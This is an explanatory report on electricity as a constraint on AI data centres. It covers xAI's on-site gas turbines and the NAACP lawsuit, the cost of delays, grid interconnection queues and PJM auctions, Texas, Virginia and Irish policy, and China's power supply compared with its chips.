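Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and smaller amounts of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The people who breathe this pollution live in neighbourhoods that were mostly poor or Black before the turbines arrived. Stanciuc reports that about 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the Southaven site are Black. Memphis already had one of the worst asthma records in the country.

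American permits depend on a plant's potential to emit, which is the tons it would release by running at full capacity all year. A plant like this normally needs a full federal review, which can add years, if it could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant. In the Southaven lawsuit, opponents estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times that threshold. Opponents later estimated more than 5,000 tons for the enlarged plant. Actual emissions would be lower if the turbines did not run constantly, but even a large error in these estimates would leave the plant above the threshold.

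The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue over the turbines at Colossus 1 in June 2025. xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit, and the county approved 15 others. In April 2026 the NAACP sued over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. By then the state's Permit Board had unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, but the temporary turbines still had no air permits.

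In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that cutting off Colossus 2 would threaten national security, since the armed forces used a version of xAI's model Grok to choose targets and analyse intelligence. The department was using the military argument for winning the AI race to defend a power station. The judge, Debra Brown, wrote on 19 October that she did not consider those concerns "relevant" to the case, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she rejected xAI's attempt to end the case. xAI had argued that the turbines were mobile and so needed no permit, but Brown decided that they were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, even though each sat on a trailer.

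The ruling let the case continue but did not stop any turbines. The NAACP had also asked for an order to shut them down during the case, and Brown had not yet ruled on that request, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Mississippi's environmental regulator said it was not bound by her opinion because it was not a party to the case.

xAI had meanwhile agreed with the regulator in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines on a fixed schedule. The 41 permanent ones will stay. Their 1.2 GW covers the size that Epoch AI estimated in September and leaves about 250 MW for the next phase, so xAI will probably need more generators or a grid connection before it finishes expanding.

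The regulator also accused xAI of starting construction in Southaven without the permits meant to keep mud and chemicals out of streams. SpaceX told investors in October that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. ServerNews' *SpaceXAI грозит штраф $6,1 млн за строительство ЦОД в Миссисипи* reports that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty would therefore equal less than two hours' revenue, which is too little to make a company wait for a permit.

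### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the 1 GW site from the 90-day training example, with its 760,000 chips, is ready except for its electricity. At the same rent of $2.40 an hour for each chip, a year's delay forgoes:

760,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = about $16 billion

A year's electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.5 billion, or one thirtieth as much. Even if the owner paid three times the normal price for power, starting a year earlier would be worth far more than the extra cost.

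The $16 billion loss applies only to chips the owner has already bought. An idle chip can work an extra year at the end of its life, but by then newer chips will have pushed down its rent. An owner who sees the delay coming can order the chips later and lose only the profit. After subtracting electricity and the $8 billion to $10 billion a year that the site and its chips cost, that profit is about $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. This is still more than the roughly $5 billion that Holbrook and colleagues give as the price of an off-grid power plant for 1 GW of computing equipment.

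Other estimates of what a gigawatt earns differ enormously. Cleanview, an energy data firm that Gaffney cites, puts the revenue at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $10 billion to $12 billion a year for 1 GW. Holbrook and colleagues say that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion, with gross margins above 90 percent, enough to repay a power plant in about 20 days. On Cleanview's figures, this would take about five or six months. Only the few companies with the most popular models could come near the higher figure. Holbrook and colleagues also work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to investors in this market. On either estimate, it makes sense to pay more to get power sooner.

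Developers of frontier models have a further reason to pay, since a year's wait could cost them a lead of only a few months.

### Pricing delay across the United States

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares a grid connection with three off-grid systems to find which is cheapest, including the cost of delay. One off-grid system uses gas turbines with diesel backup. The other two use solar panels and batteries, with one distributing alternating current around the site, as the grid does, and the other distributing direct current. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the direct-current system can leave out much of the conversion equipment.

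For each of 4,317 locations in the continental United States, they estimated the demand of a training centre hour by hour, using measurements of real training and the local weather, which affects cooling. They then looked for the cheapest design of each off-grid system that could meet the full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. Dividing the lifetime cost by the lifetime output gave a cost per kilowatt-hour, with later years counting for less. Finally they added the rent that the chips would have earned before the power arrived:

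speed-adjusted cost = (building cost + running cost + lost chip rent) ÷ electricity supplied

The study's main case is a data centre with 100,000 H100s that needs 131 MW at its peak. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, solar power with batteries would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour with direct current and 33 cents with alternating current. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. Solar is expensive because the owner has to build enough panels and batteries for the longest cloudy spell, and they are partly unused for the rest of the year. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight in a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

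Grid power is usually the cheapest option if delay is ignored. But Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. Renting out 100,000 chips at $2.40 an hour each would bring in $2.1 billion a year. If the site draws 105 MW on average, solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $190 million a year more than grid power at 6 cents. The rent from starting one year earlier would therefore cover the extra cost of solar power for about 11 years.

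*Cheapest way to power 100,000 chips after counting delay, as a share of US locations*

| | Gas plant takes 4 years | Gas plant takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries (direct current) | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Gas turbines | almost none | 35.2% |
| Grid connection | about 15% | 9.2% |

Gas does badly in the first column because places with cheap gas usually have cheap grid electricity too. With faster construction, gas is the best option in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest and the Pacific Northwest.

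The result depends heavily on the value of a chip-hour. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if an hour of a chip's time is worth more than $1.61. The threshold is below $1 in the sunniest places and above $4 in the cloudiest. Newkirk and colleagues used the full rent of $2.40, which suits an owner with chips already in storage. An owner who can postpone buying chips loses only the margin, roughly $0.80 to $1.10 an hour on the figures above. At that value, the grid would beat solar in more than half of the locations. Newkirk and colleagues regard $2.40 as a minimum, because a developer training a frontier model may value its chips well above the market rent. That is reasonable for xAI or OpenAI but less so for a company that rents out ordinary computing power.

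The study's four-year wait for gas also applies only to newly built plants. xAI had its first turbines running within months because it rented them, but Newkirk and colleagues expect the supply of rented turbines to run out. Their solar sites need hundreds or thousands of acres, and some of the protective equipment for direct current is not yet on sale. The waiting times for a grid connection come from records of new power plants, and waits for large customers may differ.

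### Turbines, engines and pipelines

Many companies have copied xAI. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American data centre capacity by the end of 2026, so most of the remaining orders still face several bottlenecks.

The first constraint is the supply of turbines. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the model, and only a few companies make the largest ones. Buyers have therefore turned to smaller machines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, a total of at least 2.1 GW, to run 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Holbrook and colleagues now count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders, up from 12 a year earlier.

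Another option is the aeroderivative turbine, which is adapted from an aircraft engine and is light and quick to start. Some firms rebuild used engines. ProEnergy, an American company, turns cores of a type that powered Boeing 747s into 48 MW generators. Google is installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines at an off-grid campus in Texas. Aeroderivative turbines burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant, which uses exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that electricity from small aeroderivative plants, of 10 to 20 MW, costs 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

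Gas prices remain a risk for as long as the plant runs. In a plant without the second turbine, each extra dollar per million British thermal units (the American unit for gas) adds about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price rose by $4, a 1 GW site running all year would pay about $400 million more. That would hurt a steelworks, but it is only about 2.5 percent of the $16 billion in chip rent.

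Pipeline and permit delays are harder to solve with money. Oracle is developing a campus in New Mexico called Project Jupiter, with 1.3 GW of computing equipment for OpenAI. Holbrook and colleagues report that pipeline delays have affected the project, and that permit delays led to an emergency switch to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and pollute less. The cloud company Nebius made the same switch in New Jersey.

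Finance can also hold up smaller developers. Applying for a grid connection used to cost a few million dollars, whereas an off-grid plant costs billions. Lenders want a customer contract before they lend, customers want a credible schedule before they sign, and developers can't offer that schedule without money for equipment deposits. xAI avoided this problem by building its plant for its own use.

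### Is electricity the main limit?

In March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS called electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. American generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, but much of the growth was in wind and solar, which replaced coal. Grid planners count only the share of each source's capacity that they can rely on when demand peaks. The largest American grid operator counts 84 percent of coal capacity, 34 percent of onshore wind and 13 percent of solar. By this measure capacity had stagnated, so every new gigawatt of data centres needed a new gigawatt of reliable generation. CSIS also claimed that the largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already owned. That November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having chips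 in inventory that he couldn't plug in.

In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued the opposite, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Their colleague Ostrovsky makes a supporting point, that companies able to afford the chips can also afford power plants.

CSIS and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. CSIS asked how soon a site could get electricity, and the evidence for 2025 and 2026 mostly supports its view, since a company with enough grid power would not hire dozens of noisy, inefficient turbines. Epoch AI asked whether the United States could eventually supply enough, and the 75 GW of orders suggests that it can. If an off-grid site needs 1.5 GW of generating capacity for each GW of computing equipment, as OpenAI's Texas site does, those orders could power about 50 GW of servers. The memory shortage limits manufacturers to 25 GW of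 servers a year, so that is two years' output. On this estimate, chips could become a tighter limit than power if most of the generating equipment arrives on time.

Works in Progress, a magazine about technology and economics, proposes a third explanation, that the United States has enough energy but takes too long to connect new data centres and power plants to the grid. On this view, companies generate power on site to avoid the wait, and doing so would become less valuable if the queue got shorter or if grid operators connected customers who agreed to reduce their demand at busy times. Companies that built their own plants could still use them as backup, as xAI has done at Colossus 1.

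## Waiting for a grid connection in Virginia and Texas

Most data centres still depend on the grid, which is usually the cheapest source of power for owners who can wait for a connection. Northern Virginia is the world's largest data centre market, with 13 percent of global capacity in 2024, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature. Texas is the fastest-growing market in the United States. In both states, a large new site can wait years for a connection.

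### How a site gets connected

Engineers plan a grid to work in the hottest or coldest hours of the year, even if a major line fails. A large new site can overload lines many miles away, so a company must complete five steps before it can draw power.

1. The company submits a request with the site's location, maximum power and start date. It pays a deposit and usually has to prove that it controls the land.
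2. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid, simulate the busiest hours and note which lines and transformers would overload.
3. They estimate the cost of upgrading that equipment and the company's share of it.
4. The company withdraws, or goes on to a more detailed study of the connection itself and then signs an agreement.
5. The utility builds the upgrades and connects the site.

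New power plants go through the same steps in a separate queue. Virginia belongs to the grid of PJM Interconnection, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM manages the queue for power plants, while local utilities such as Dominion Energy handle requests from data centres. A data centre can therefore have a finished power line but still depend on plants waiting in PJM's queue. In early 2025 the utility in northern Virginia was quoting waits of more than seven years for data centres above 100 MW, according to *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, an article by Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations.

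The median power plant waited 55 months to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). One reason is that joining the queue used to cost very little, and grid operators handled requests in the order they arrived. Developers couldn't tell in advance where a connection would be cheap, so many requested several and kept the best. They withdrew 72 percent of the requests they had made since 2000, and each withdrawal could force engineers to redo the studies of projects further back in the queue.

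Suppose a line has room for another 350 MW, and three companies apply one after another to connect 200 MW each. The first fits, but the second doesn't, so engineers ask it to pay for a $90 million upgrade that would also make room for the third. If the second company withdraws, the third unexpectedly gets the $90 million bill and may withdraw too. If engineers study all three together, the companies split the bill, paying $30 million each, or $45 million each if one withdraws.

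Most American grid operators now study projects in groups like this and ask for larger deposits. Works in Progress argues that they should also auction places at the front of the queue, because a developer's bid would show how likely its project is to succeed. Even with faster studies, developers would still have to wait for construction. Those who signed agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months for them, and most then had to wait for upgrades. American buyers were waiting two to five years for large transformers in 2024, up from less than one year in 2020. China has avoided much of this delay by building lines and power stations ahead of demand.

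### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM pays power plant owners for the electricity they sell and for promising to be available when demand is highest. It sets the payment for availability, called the capacity price, by auction. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a year beginning in June, adds a reserve, and accepts offers from the cheapest up until it has enough or reaches a price limit. All accepted offers receive the same price. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

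*PJM's capacity auctions*

| Year of supply | Price ($ per MW per day) | Total ($ billion) | Reserve obtained (target) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% (17.7%) | none |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% (17.8%) | none |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% (18.6%) | none |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,516 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 |

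PJM sets its reserve target so that it should run short no more than once in ten years. PJM (2026) says the shortfall will force it to operate with thinner reserves and more risk, but that does not mean it expects blackouts. The target rose from 18.6 percent for 2026/27 to 20 percent for the two following years, which accounts for a small part of the shortfall.

Data centres explain much of the price increase, but probably not all of it. For 2025/26 PJM also began to count power plants' reliable output more strictly, so it bought 8 percent less capacity than the year before. Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the cost of the latest auction to data centres (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). His firm attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions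 to them. Bowring is not neutral, since he wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, but PJM's board also accepts that rising data centre demand is a root cause of the shortage.

PJM's latest auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and improvements to old ones, although high prices should attract new plants. PJM held the auction 23 months before the year of supply, whereas the median plant waits 55 months to connect. The governors of the PJM states and federal regulators had also agreed to limit the price. PJM calculates that without the limit, the price would have been $554.72 and the auction would have cost customers $13.3 billion more, for only 77 MW of extra capacity. However, the limit could discourage investors from building plants for later years.

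PJM plans to respond with a one-off purchase of up to 6,831 MW, with contracts of up to 15 years for plants that start by 2032. On 29 September 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, accepted the plan but suspended it until 28 February 2027. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) explains that FERC was mainly concerned that PJM's formula might miss some data centres and pass their costs on to other customers. In October PJM proposed dividing the cost based on the growth in large users' demand and starting the purchase on 1 March 2027 (Phillips, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*).

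The next regular auction, for 2029/30, was scheduled for 9 to 15 December 2026. Consumer advocates in five states asked FERC to postpone it until PJM removed data centres from its forecast, since many of the centres might never open. PJM replied that it was already short of capacity and should not buy less, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

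### Who pays for the shortage?

At a capacity price of $325, a data centre that draws 1 GW at the grid's busiest time pays about $112 million a year for capacity, less than 1 percent of the roughly $16 billion a year its chips would rent for. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the same moment pays about $28 a month, compared with about $3 at the 2024/25 price. The charge can therefore hurt households while remaining far too small to deter an AI company.

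Actual bills depend on the state and the utility. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant* reports that New Jersey's utility regulator blamed capacity prices for most of a $23 to $28 rise in monthly bills in June 2025. In Maryland, customers of one utility expected to pay $2.50 more a month in 2026/27, and customers of another $3.36 less after credits. Dominion owns many of the plants that supply its Virginia customers, and the higher capacity price those plants earn offsets part of what Dominion pays.

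JLARC estimated in 2024 that a typical household supplied by Dominion could pay $14 to $37 a month more by 2040, in constant dollars, for generation and transmission. An independent study JLARC commissioned found that data centres were paying their full share of current costs. Data centres can pay their full share and still raise costs for everyone, because new power plants and lines cost more than the old ones, and a shortage raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including the capacity it would have needed without data centres.

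Virginia's electricity use was flat from 2006 to 2020. JLARC forecast that demand would double within ten years if nothing held it back. Supplying even half of the growth would require a new 1,500 MW gas plant every two years for 15 years, if the state ignored its clean energy law. Utilities could also build for data centres that never open or soon close, leaving other customers to pay. Virginia's regulator responded in November 2025 by creating a separate class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more. From 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not.

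The IEA found in 2026 that there was no clear link yet between data centre growth and electricity prices. New customers can also lower prices when a grid has spare capacity, because they share the fixed cost of its lines and power plants. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that prices had recently risen less in American states where demand had grown. But PJM's higher capacity prices only took effect in June 2025, so earlier data could not include them. PJM's customers are probably now paying for the shortage, even though there is no clear link worldwide.

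### The queue in Texas

Texas runs most of its electricity system separately from the rest of the country, through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). In February 2021 a winter storm shut down many of the state's power plants and gas wells. Millions of people lost power for days, and more than 200 died. Texans have since been wary of anything that might strain the grid.

In June 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for customers that want 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must let the grid operator, ERCOT, cut their supply in an emergency before it has to black out homes. ERCOT can also order data centres to use their backup generators. Companies must pay at least $100,000 for the first study of their connection request and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas.

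Data centres were requesting 143.5 GW in October 2025. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ERCOT had requests for 474 GW from more than 1,800 projects, with about 90 percent of that capacity for data centres. Texas's record demand, set on 22 July 2026, was 91 GW.

Companies are unlikely to build all of this. Ninety percent of 474 GW is about 427 GW, more than three times the capacity of all the data centres in the world. Memory makers can currently supply enough for 25 GW of AI servers a year, and each gigawatt of servers needs 1.4 GW of site power, so filling 427 GW of sites would take about 12 years. Some developers request power in several places but intend to build in only one. Others have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Data centre requests to AEP, a utility in Ohio, fell from over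 30 GW to 13 GW after the state made large customers commit to paying for most of the power they reserved.

ERCOT had planned a similar filter. It would study the first large group of projects together, as "Batch Zero", and most applicants had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site, that is $50 million. A speculator with no customers might struggle to raise that much, but it is only about 0.1 percent of the cost of building and equipping a 1 GW AI data centre.

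On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre project, and to connect no new ones until the audit was finished. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The audit must cover each project's finances, owners, electricity and water use, and effects on its neighbours. ERCOT aimed to finish it by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

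National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* argues that the audit could help well-funded projects by removing speculative ones. It also criticises Abbott for ordering regulators to reject projects that fail the audit without saying what a project must do to pass. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that sites with their own generators are exempt. The pause therefore gives companies in a hurry another reason to burn gas on site. New York had begun its own year-long pause in July.

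Companies can spend money to shorten many delays, but they can't pay to end a governor's pause. Abbott had called Texas the epicentre of AI less than a year earlier. He changed course while public opposition to data centres was growing over bills, water and the grid. A country's lead in computing capacity can therefore depend on whether voters tolerate data centres.

### Using the grid outside its busiest hours

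Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, but demand is usually much lower. In the 22 American grid areas covered by *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), demand averaged only 53 percent of its highest level. The study examined how much new demand these areas could serve without new power plants if the new customers cut back when the grid was busiest.

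They took the hourly demand in each area from 2016 to 2024 and found the highest demand in summer and in winter. They then added a constant new demand to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the old seasonal peak, the new customers had to give up the excess:

share given up = electricity cut over the year ÷ (new demand × 8,760 hours)

Suppose demand on a grid peaks at 100 GW, and data centres add 10 GW. The total exceeds 100 GW only when the original demand is above 90 GW. If that happens for 150 hours a year, and the original demand averages 93 GW in those hours, the data centres have to cut 3 GW on average. That is 150 × 3 = 450 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.5 percent of the 87,600 they would otherwise have used.

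Norris and colleagues repeated this for different amounts of new demand until they found how much each area could add for a given share. Together the 22 areas cover about 95 percent of peak demand in the continental United States.

*New demand the grids could serve if it cuts back at peak times*

| Share of electricity given up | New demand | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
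|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Cutting half a percent of a year's electricity use at full power is equivalent to shutting down for 44 hours. Norris and colleagues spread the cut over 177 hours, reducing power by about a quarter on average. Of the 98 GW, 18 GW would be in PJM and 10 GW in Texas. The total is close to the 100 GW that American AI data centres might need by 2030 if the trend continues.

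Sivaram, who founded a company that sells software for adjusting data centres' power use, Emerald AI, concluded in a piece for CFR that data centres could connect about 100 GW without any new lines or power plants. But Norris and colleagues did not model transmission, and they warn that a data centre could stay within the total for its region and still overload the lines near it. Their 98 GW is therefore an estimate of spare generation. Connection studies are done largely to find overloaded lines, so the grid could probably connect much less without upgrades.

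The cuts would also come close together, with 92 percent falling in summer in one Arizona area and 92 percent in winter in California. A data centre might have to cut back every evening of a week-long heatwave, when its neighbours were also looking for spare power. The 177 hours are an average over nine years, and a year with an exceptional winter could need far more. Backup generators would not always help, because Virginia limits pollution by allowing data centres to run most of their diesel generators only in emergencies or for maintenance tests.

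The cost of idle chips is a weaker objection. The 1 GW site in the earlier examples would lose 44 hours of rent a year on 760,000 chips, or about $80 million. Starting a year earlier would bring in at least $5.5 billion in profit, enough to cover such losses for almost 70 years. The owner could also avoid switching chips off by running them all a little more slowly or sending customers' requests to another site. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing when grids were under stress, in places including Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. However, some data centre companies have promised their customers almost uninterrupted service and would have to change those contracts.

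PJM is developing rules, called Connect and Manage, that would let large users connect sooner if they agree to cut their power use when necessary. If data centres gave up their claim to power at peak times, PJM would not have to buy capacity for them, and its shortfall would shrink. Texas already does something similar for power plants, which can connect before the lines around them are ready if they accept being cut off when those lines are full. According to Works in Progress, this is much of the reason power plants move through ERCOT's queue quickly.

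### When the load changes suddenly

A grid itself stores almost no electricity, so generators must match demand from second to second. If demand jumps, the generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If demand drops, the frequency rises. Control systems correct small changes in frequency, but large ones can damage equipment or make it disconnect.

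Sudden swings in a training run's power use make this harder. A change of a few hundred megawatts is small for PJM as a whole, but it makes the voltage near the data centre rise and fall. Lights may flicker, and transformers wear out faster. Groups of generators in a large grid also naturally sway against one another, usually once every one to ten seconds, and a load that pulses at the same rate can make the swaying grow. Faster pulses can twist the shafts of nearby turbines. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these risks in a 2025 paper.

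Data centres can smooth these swings with batteries or by storing energy in the servers themselves. Developers have also programmed chips to do useless calculations during pauses in training, which is easy to arrange but wastes electricity.

Many data centres can also disconnect from the grid at the same time. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. In response, about 60 data centres switched to backup power, and within seconds the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. Operators had to reduce generation quickly and bring the voltage down. Nobody lost power, but the same reaction from several times as many data centres could be much harder to control. This risk also complicates the Duke proposal, because data centres that cut back at busy times would have to do so gradually.

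### Ireland

Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and more than all the homes in its towns and cities. Virginia's share was similar, about a quarter in 2023 by EPRI's estimate. But Virginia can import electricity from a dozen other states, while Ireland has a few undersea cables for imports. Most Irish data centres are also around Dublin, where the power lines are already congested.

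In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to consider whether a new data centre was in a crowded area, whether it could generate its own power and whether it could cut its demand when asked. In practice, the grid operator stopped offering connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume until about 2028. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 instructions with a new policy. A new data centre must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can supply as much power as it requests from the grid, and these must also sell electricity to the market. Within about six years, it must match 80 percent of its annual use with electricity from new Irish renewable sources.

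Virginia's legislature has so far made less use than Ireland of its power to refuse grid connections. JLARC's *Recommendations for Legislative Action* (2024) suggested clarifying that utilities may delay a customer they can't supply but may not turn it away. Under the Irish policy, a company that can't find generators doesn't get connected. A company that can find them has to pay for a power station as well as the grid connection, so it saves much less by waiting for the grid than it would in Virginia.

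## China's plentiful electricity and limited supply of chips

China generates far more electricity than the United States and adds power plants much faster. Several American technology executives think this could decide the AI contest, and in September 2025 OpenAI called the difference the "electron gap". OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reported that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity the year before, equal to a third of total US capacity. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the United States had added only 51 GW and could not keep its advantage in AI if the gap persisted. It asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. Elon Musk predicted that China's computing power would eventually "far exceed the rest of the world", partly because of its electricity, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China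 has*.

OpenAI stood to benefit from raising the alarm, since the same letter asked for tax credits for AI servers and faster environmental permits. The electricity gap is real, but OpenAI compared only gigawatts, and China also needs chips to turn its electricity into computing.

### Generation in the two countries

China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times the American total, according to The Straits Times. American government figures are consistent with this ratio. EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026) puts American wind and solar output at 760 TWh, which implies a total of about 4,470 TWh.

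China's official power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, projects that capacity will rise from 3,890 GW to 5,400 GW. The increase of about 1,500 GW is more than the European Union's entire capacity. At about 300 GW a year, it would still be a slowdown from 2025, when China added 543 GW, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). Chinese officials often set energy targets that they easily beat.

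Most of the 543 GW was solar panels and wind turbines, which generate much less electricity than they would at full capacity all year. The capacity factors below are assumptions.

*Average output of the wind and solar power that China added in 2025*

| | Capacity added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13–15% | 41–47 |
| Wind | 119 | 24–27% | 29–32 |
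| **Total** | **434** | | **70–79** |

China's actual output supports the lower end. Wind and solar supplied 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2025, or about 2,300 TWh, according to the government's website, gov.cn (2026). Wind and solar capacity averaged roughly 1,620 GW that year, so it ran at about 16 percent of its maximum. At that rate, the 434 GW would average 70 GW and produce about 610 TWh in a full year. American wind and solar output grew by 88 TWh in 2025, although that includes plants that opened partway through the year.

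China will need most of this new electricity for other things. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *新興產業推升需求 陸每年新增三個上海用電量* that Chinese officials expect demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, as much as three cities the size of Shanghai use. Computing accounts for about 100 TWh of that. The wind and solar power that China added in its record year would therefore just about cover one year's growth.

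AI takes up a much smaller share of China's electricity than of America's. AI data centres drawing 50 GW all year would use 438 TWh, which is about 4 percent of Chinese generation and 10 percent of American generation. Data centres of all kinds now use similar amounts of electricity in the two countries.

*Electricity used by data centres (TWh, with the share of national electricity use)*

| | China | United States |
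|---|---|---|
| Recent use | 170 in 2025 (1.6%) | 192 in 2024 (4.7%) |
| Forecast for 2030 | 800 (about 6%) | 649 (11.8%) |

The Chinese figures come from the National Energy Administration and the American ones from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, both as reported in Li (2026), *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts a similar 774 TWh for China, but a year earlier it forecast 479 TWh, according to TechRadar's *Kinas datacenter väntas förbruka mer el än hela Sydkorea år 2030*. Because its forecast rose by 60 percent in a year, it is only a rough guide.

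### How China builds

Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of China's grid. They build to five-year plans, and under the newest one, officials are to plan power and computing projects together. David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity quoted in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), says the state pays for projects before the demand exists and accepts that some will fail. American investors usually want their money back within three to five years, too soon for a power project that takes a decade.

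Chinese data centre companies therefore rarely worry about electricity supply. In Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026), an industry official says that Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each employ 200 to 300 people to find energy, while a Chinese computing company may not need any.

China's best wind and sunshine and much of its coal are in the north and west, but most of its people live in the east. Grid companies connect these regions with ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800 kilovolts or more. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, and because heat loss is proportional to the square of the current, the line loses only a quarter as much energy. S&P Global counts 46 of these lines at the end of 2025. West-to-east transmission capacity was 340 GW that year, and the power-system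 plan calls for more than 420 GW by 2030.

China can move electricity between regions more easily than the United States, which has three largely separate grids and far fewer long-distance lines. But the Global Times article exaggerates this advantage when it describes a "nationally unified grid" that can move power anywhere and that the United States can't match. The Chinese government's plan describes separate regional grids with links between them. It aims to raise the provinces' capacity to help one another from 80 GW to 120 GW, which is small for a country with 3,890 GW of power plants.

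### How much of it is spare

Fishman says that China's reserve margin, the capacity a country has beyond its highest demand, has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent in American regions. But the official plan puts China's "supply adequacy" in 2025 at less than 1.1 and requires it to exceed 1.1 by 2030. An energy official, Ge Ju, explained that 1.1 means supply is 10 percent above peak demand. By that measure, China's margin in 2025 was below 10 percent, smaller than the 14.7 percent that PJM obtained in its latest auction, though China and PJM may not calculate the margin in quite the same way.

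Fishman probably counted capacity that is unavailable when the country needs it. China had 1,840 GW of wind and solar at the end of 2025, but solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening. Many provinces rationed electricity in the autumn of 2021, when coal was scarce and expensive, and Sichuan closed factories to save electricity during a drought in August 2022.

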